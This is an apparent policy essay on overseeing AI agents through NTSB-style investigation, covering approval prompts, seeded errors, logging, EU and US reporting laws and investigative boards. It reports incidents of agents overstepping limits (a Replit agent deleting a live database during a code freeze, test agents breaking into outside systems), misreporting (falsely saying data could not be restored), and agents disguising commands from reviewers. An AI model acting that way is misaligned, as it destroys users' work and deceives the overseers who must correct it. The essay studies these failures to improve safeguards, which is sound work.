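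If developers remove most approval prompts, they have to decide which to keep. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each of Claude's code reviews himself before another team sees it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is a sensible place to keep human review, but it depends on people following the advice. A stricter design would stop the agent until a named person had approved the change.

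Reducing the number of prompts will not be enough on its own, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could have built up. Some software requires users to type the name of whatever they are about to delete. This shows that they read the name, but not that they understood the command, and they may learn to type without thinking.

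Seeded errors test reviewers more directly. The maker or employer occasionally inserts a harmless fake error and records whether the reviewer catches it, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A few seeded errors are enough to identify a very poor reviewer. Out of five, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss three or more less than 1% of the time, while one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss that many about 98% of the time.

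Anthropic used this method to measure attention, and did not test whether it improves attention. It might, because people in the laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues missed more than half of the hazards when hazards were very rare, and seeding makes errors more common. But reviewers may learn to recognise the fake errors or grow tired of them. The fakes also need to resemble real errors, which are often harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command.

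### Recording what the user saw

H-26-3 sets out what a Level 2 car should record about its automation. A similar log for an AI agent would need to include the action the agent proposed, what appeared on the user's screen, what the user approved and what happened next. It should also show which permission mode was on and what the classifier blocked. The agent's maker would have to build the log and keep it where the agent cannot edit it.

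The log should record what the user saw separately from what the agent did, because the two can differ. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers changed only the text on the testers' screens, so a log of commands alone would have shown nothing unusual. Recording how long the user took to approve each command would also help. A user who approves a 20-line command in half a second has not read it, although a long pause is weak evidence that they did, since they may have been away from the screen.

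Anthropic's study of real sessions shows that the company already keeps fairly detailed records. The model that graded the sessions also rated how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which helps distinguish agent errors from bad requests. The study included only accounts that had agreed to share their data, so it is incomplete in the same way as Ford's data, which lacks owners who decline to transmit theirs. The records also stay with the company. If makers published their agents' failures and the total number of actions their agents take, outsiders could calculate a failure rate, the kind of figure that NHTSA's crash database cannot supply.

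### What employers would have to do

A law firm, hospital or software company can train its staff and check their work, as a shipping line can. Training should include examples of the AI tool failing, because the Royal Majesty's second officer had mostly seen his system work correctly. One named person should be responsible for checking the output against a source the tool did not produce. The Illinois law firm had several reviewers, but lead counsel did not think checking the cases was part of his job.

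The EU's AI Act includes a weak version of the training duty, requiring companies that provide or use AI systems to work on their staff's understanding of AI. Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, this has been an "obligation of means", according to A&O Shearman (2026). Abreu Advogados says companies must still promote adequate knowledge but no longer have to ensure a specific level. A company could comply by running an ineffective course, and the results of Volvo's half-hour class suggest that many courses would have little effect.

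Employers also need to know which systems their staff use, because they cannot audit a system's reviewers if they have no record of the system. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* cites an audit of the US Department of Agriculture, which found that 73 of its 82 identified AI uses lacked authorisation to operate and were missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system. Some companies, such as Garner Health, set controls centrally. It made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

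Many users have no employer to supervise their work. People representing themselves account for about 59% of the American cases in Charlotin's database. Only the makers of the tools or the courts could provide safeguards for these people.

### The Replit incident in the NTSB's form

No independent body is known to have investigated the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, but the public accounts are detailed enough to suggest what an NTSB-style report might conclude. The loss was modest. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the deleted data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The article also reports that Replit was using one database for preview, testing and production.

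| Draft finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent deleted data from the live database during a code freeze | Evidence: Lemkin's account of the freeze, and Replit's acknowledgement of the deletion |
| 2. The test and live versions of the app shared one database | Evidence: heise online's account |
| 3. Replit left it to developers to separate them | Evidence: the spokesperson's statement |
| 4. No technical control enforced the freeze | Inference: the agent was able to delete the data |
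| 5. A usable backup existed, although the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data | Evidence: Lemkin recovered it |
| 6. The agent's false statement delayed the recovery | Conjecture: the public accounts give no precise timeline |
| 7. Lemkin trusted the freeze instruction too much | Conjecture: it rests on his later remarks |

A draft probable cause might read: "The probable cause was the agent's deletion of data in a live database that Replit's default arrangement allowed it to modify during development. The lack of any technical enforcement of the code freeze contributed to the loss." The draft leaves out overreliance because there is too little evidence for it. The Stack suggested that Lemkin accepted the agent's claim about the backup because he had not read the manual. That may be true, but it concerns the recovery and does not explain the deletion.

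| Recipient | Draft recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replit | Separate test and live databases by default, and give the agent no permission to change live data | Evidence: this would have blocked the deletion |
| 2. Replit | Provide a freeze that blocks all changes by the agent until the user lifts it outside the chat | Evidence that the instruction failed; conjecture that users would keep the freeze on |
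| 3. Replit | After any deletion, show the available backups on screen, using the backup system's own records | Evidence that the agent was wrong; conjecture that this would have sped up the recovery |
| 4. Replit | Log each command, what the user saw and what the user approved | Conjecture: a log might have explained the deletion but would not have prevented it |
| 5. Other makers of coding agents | Test whether default settings let an agent change live data, and publish the result | Conjecture: one incident cannot show whether other products share the fault |

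On the NTSB's scale, the first recommendation would probably rate "Closed, Acceptable Action" once someone outside Replit had confirmed the change. Replit's planning-only mode might count as an acceptable alternative to the enforced freeze. The cause of the deletion remains unknown, and to determine it an investigator would need the agent's full log, including any record of whether Lemkin saw an approval prompt.

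### Where the analogy fails

A carmaker can list the roads on which its system should run, and Ford's BlueCruise checks the car's location against a map. A general assistant is harder to limit this way because people use it for legal research, medical advice and computer code, and no comparable list shows which tasks it does reliably. Makers can still restrict a system's access to particular tools and data, so limits suit agents better than assistants. But an agent can make a bad decision with data it is allowed to use.

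Reviewing AI output also has no equivalent of the driver's gaze. Software can record whether a reviewer scrolled to the end, opened a source or changed a word, but someone who does all three may still have missed the error. Scrolling is a poorer guide than gaze, which is itself imperfect, since some of the Volvo drivers watched the road and still hit the obstacle.

Most car crashes are obvious at once, but an invented quotation may go unnoticed for months. By then the author has forgotten what he checked, and the system may have overwritten its logs and backups. Recommendation H-26-2 would have cars notify their maker after a crash, but nothing comparable to an airbag deployment would alert an AI maker when a lawyer files a false citation. AI makers would need to keep records for longer and look for errors by sampling finished work.

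AI products also change faster than investigators can report on them. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's rival Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. By the time it published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of the feature tested, which Anthropic said could change the results. NHTSA raised the same difficulty about cars in 2020, but the problem is worse for AI products. Recommendations about permissions or backups should last longer than those that name a specific behaviour, which may be out of date by the time they are published.

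The most serious difference is that an agent's user may not know enough to supervise it. Almost any driver can recognise a stopped car, but someone who uses an agent because he cannot write code may be unable to recognise a dangerous command however carefully he reads it. A better-placed prompt would help him only if it explained the consequences in terms he understood. This strengthens the case for limits on the agent and for independent checks by software or specialists.

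Some differences between AI systems and partially automated cars make the recommendations easier to apply. Most of an AI agent's actions can wait a few seconds for a check, but those of a car at 70 mph cannot. Companies can also test a safeguard on a thousand people without endangering anyone.

### Legal duties to oversee and report

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses over-trust directly. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias as a tendency that overseers should be aware of. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement. Under the amended *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply to stand-alone systems in sensitive fields from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.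 Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the sensitive fields.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days under the Act as adopted in 2024. The chapter containing this duty was not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the duty probably has little practical effect yet. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it was still preparing guidance on how to report.

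According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU's AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive reports of serious incidents involving them. Having these reports in one place would help investigators compare incidents across Europe. Replit's agent would probably fall outside both articles, since writing software is not one of the listed high-risk fields.

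In the United States, states have acted first on incident reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws cover severe dangers rather than everyday over-trust. Their future is uncertain because President Trump issued an executive order that attempts to stop states from regulating AI. *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation to Block Trump’s Executive Order* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025) describes a bill to prevent the administration from carrying out the order.

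Federal reporting duties exist only as proposals. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). It would give developers seven days from discovery to report events such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, it would require large AI companies to report serious safety incidents and be able to shut down their most advanced models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

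If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that learns of an incident late can also report it late. NHTSA's reporting order has the same weakness, and Ford had to report the San Antonio crash only after reading about it on a forum. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency in June 2026, but that the company did not learn of it until August. The Australian prime minister said that OpenAI told his government on 10 September, by emailing a general inbox.

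### Who would investigate

Johnson's article describes a bill by Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The board could subpoena witnesses and would also examine near misses, but it would not assign fault or liability. ExecutiveGov adds that the board would publish its recommendations and run a voluntary system for anonymous reports of near misses. Such a system could encourage users to report mistakes they would otherwise hide.

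A bipartisan House bill from November 2026, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would put a similar board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would have no enforcement power and could open an investigation only by majority vote. It would be less independent than the NTSB, which is outside the department whose agencies it criticises. That could matter if poor government oversight had contributed to an incident.

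Both boards would investigate major cyber incidents, so neither would probably examine the Replit deletion, a misread scan or a run of false citations. Professional regulators and courts come closest to investigating those cases, but they mostly decide whether to punish someone. To copy the NTSB fully, a board would also need a wider remit, a deadline for replies to its recommendations and public grades for those replies.

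The nearest American precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that made recommendations after major cyberattacks. The board was easily disbanded. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring it back.

Companies can also let outsiders investigate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation that followed is a useful precedent, although the incident did not involve a user over-trusting a product. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the investigation's terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract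 to it from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice, the second time to provide fuller data after they had pointed out gaps. They published their findings about six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB took 25 months to complete its BlueCruise investigation. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

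The terms also gave OpenAI more control over the investigation than Ford had over the NTSB's. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, could redact non-public information and gave feedback on the draft's emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their judgement calls, but stood by their conclusions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's planned remedies, which were out of scope, whereas NTSB reports are meant to improve remedies. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged that root-cause investigations cover whether a developer's countermeasures would work.

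The investigators had so much text that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands as others, though only on a small scale. A recorder that an agent can write to is therefore not a safe source of evidence.

### The case against the transport model

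The record of the NTSB, a respected investigator, is one reason to doubt that a new board for AI would achieve much by publishing advice. *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down' after 67 deaths* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment to receive the positions of other aircraft. There was still no general requirement to do so in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the House and Senate were still deadlocked over rival bills in July 2026, 18 months after the collision.

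The NTSB's chair told senators that Congress could require recipients to adopt the agency's recommendations, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026). That might work for a list that Congress has already read, but a standing rule would let an investigator regulate without the duty to weigh costs that regulators have.

The accident investigation model may also be poorly suited to AI errors. Spending two years on an air crash makes sense because crashes are rare and terrible. AI errors are common and mostly small, so a detailed study of one false citation would add little to the thousand already on record. Random audits and experiments would show how often people miss errors and which safeguards help. For example, Anthropic learned more about approval prompts from 1,053 testers than it could have from investigating the Replit deletion.

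Road investigators also assume that a Level 2 driver must remain the final safeguard, and look for ways to keep that driver alert. AI rules that copied this approach could keep people clicking through prompts when software would do the job better. But when one company builds both the agent and the software that checks it, the two may miss the same problems. In Anthropic's test, 110 dangerous commands got past both the classifier and the tester.

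Lawmakers may decide how to apply these recommendations to deployed AI systems for political reasons, before the evidence settles the question. Johnson (2026) reported in early December, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.
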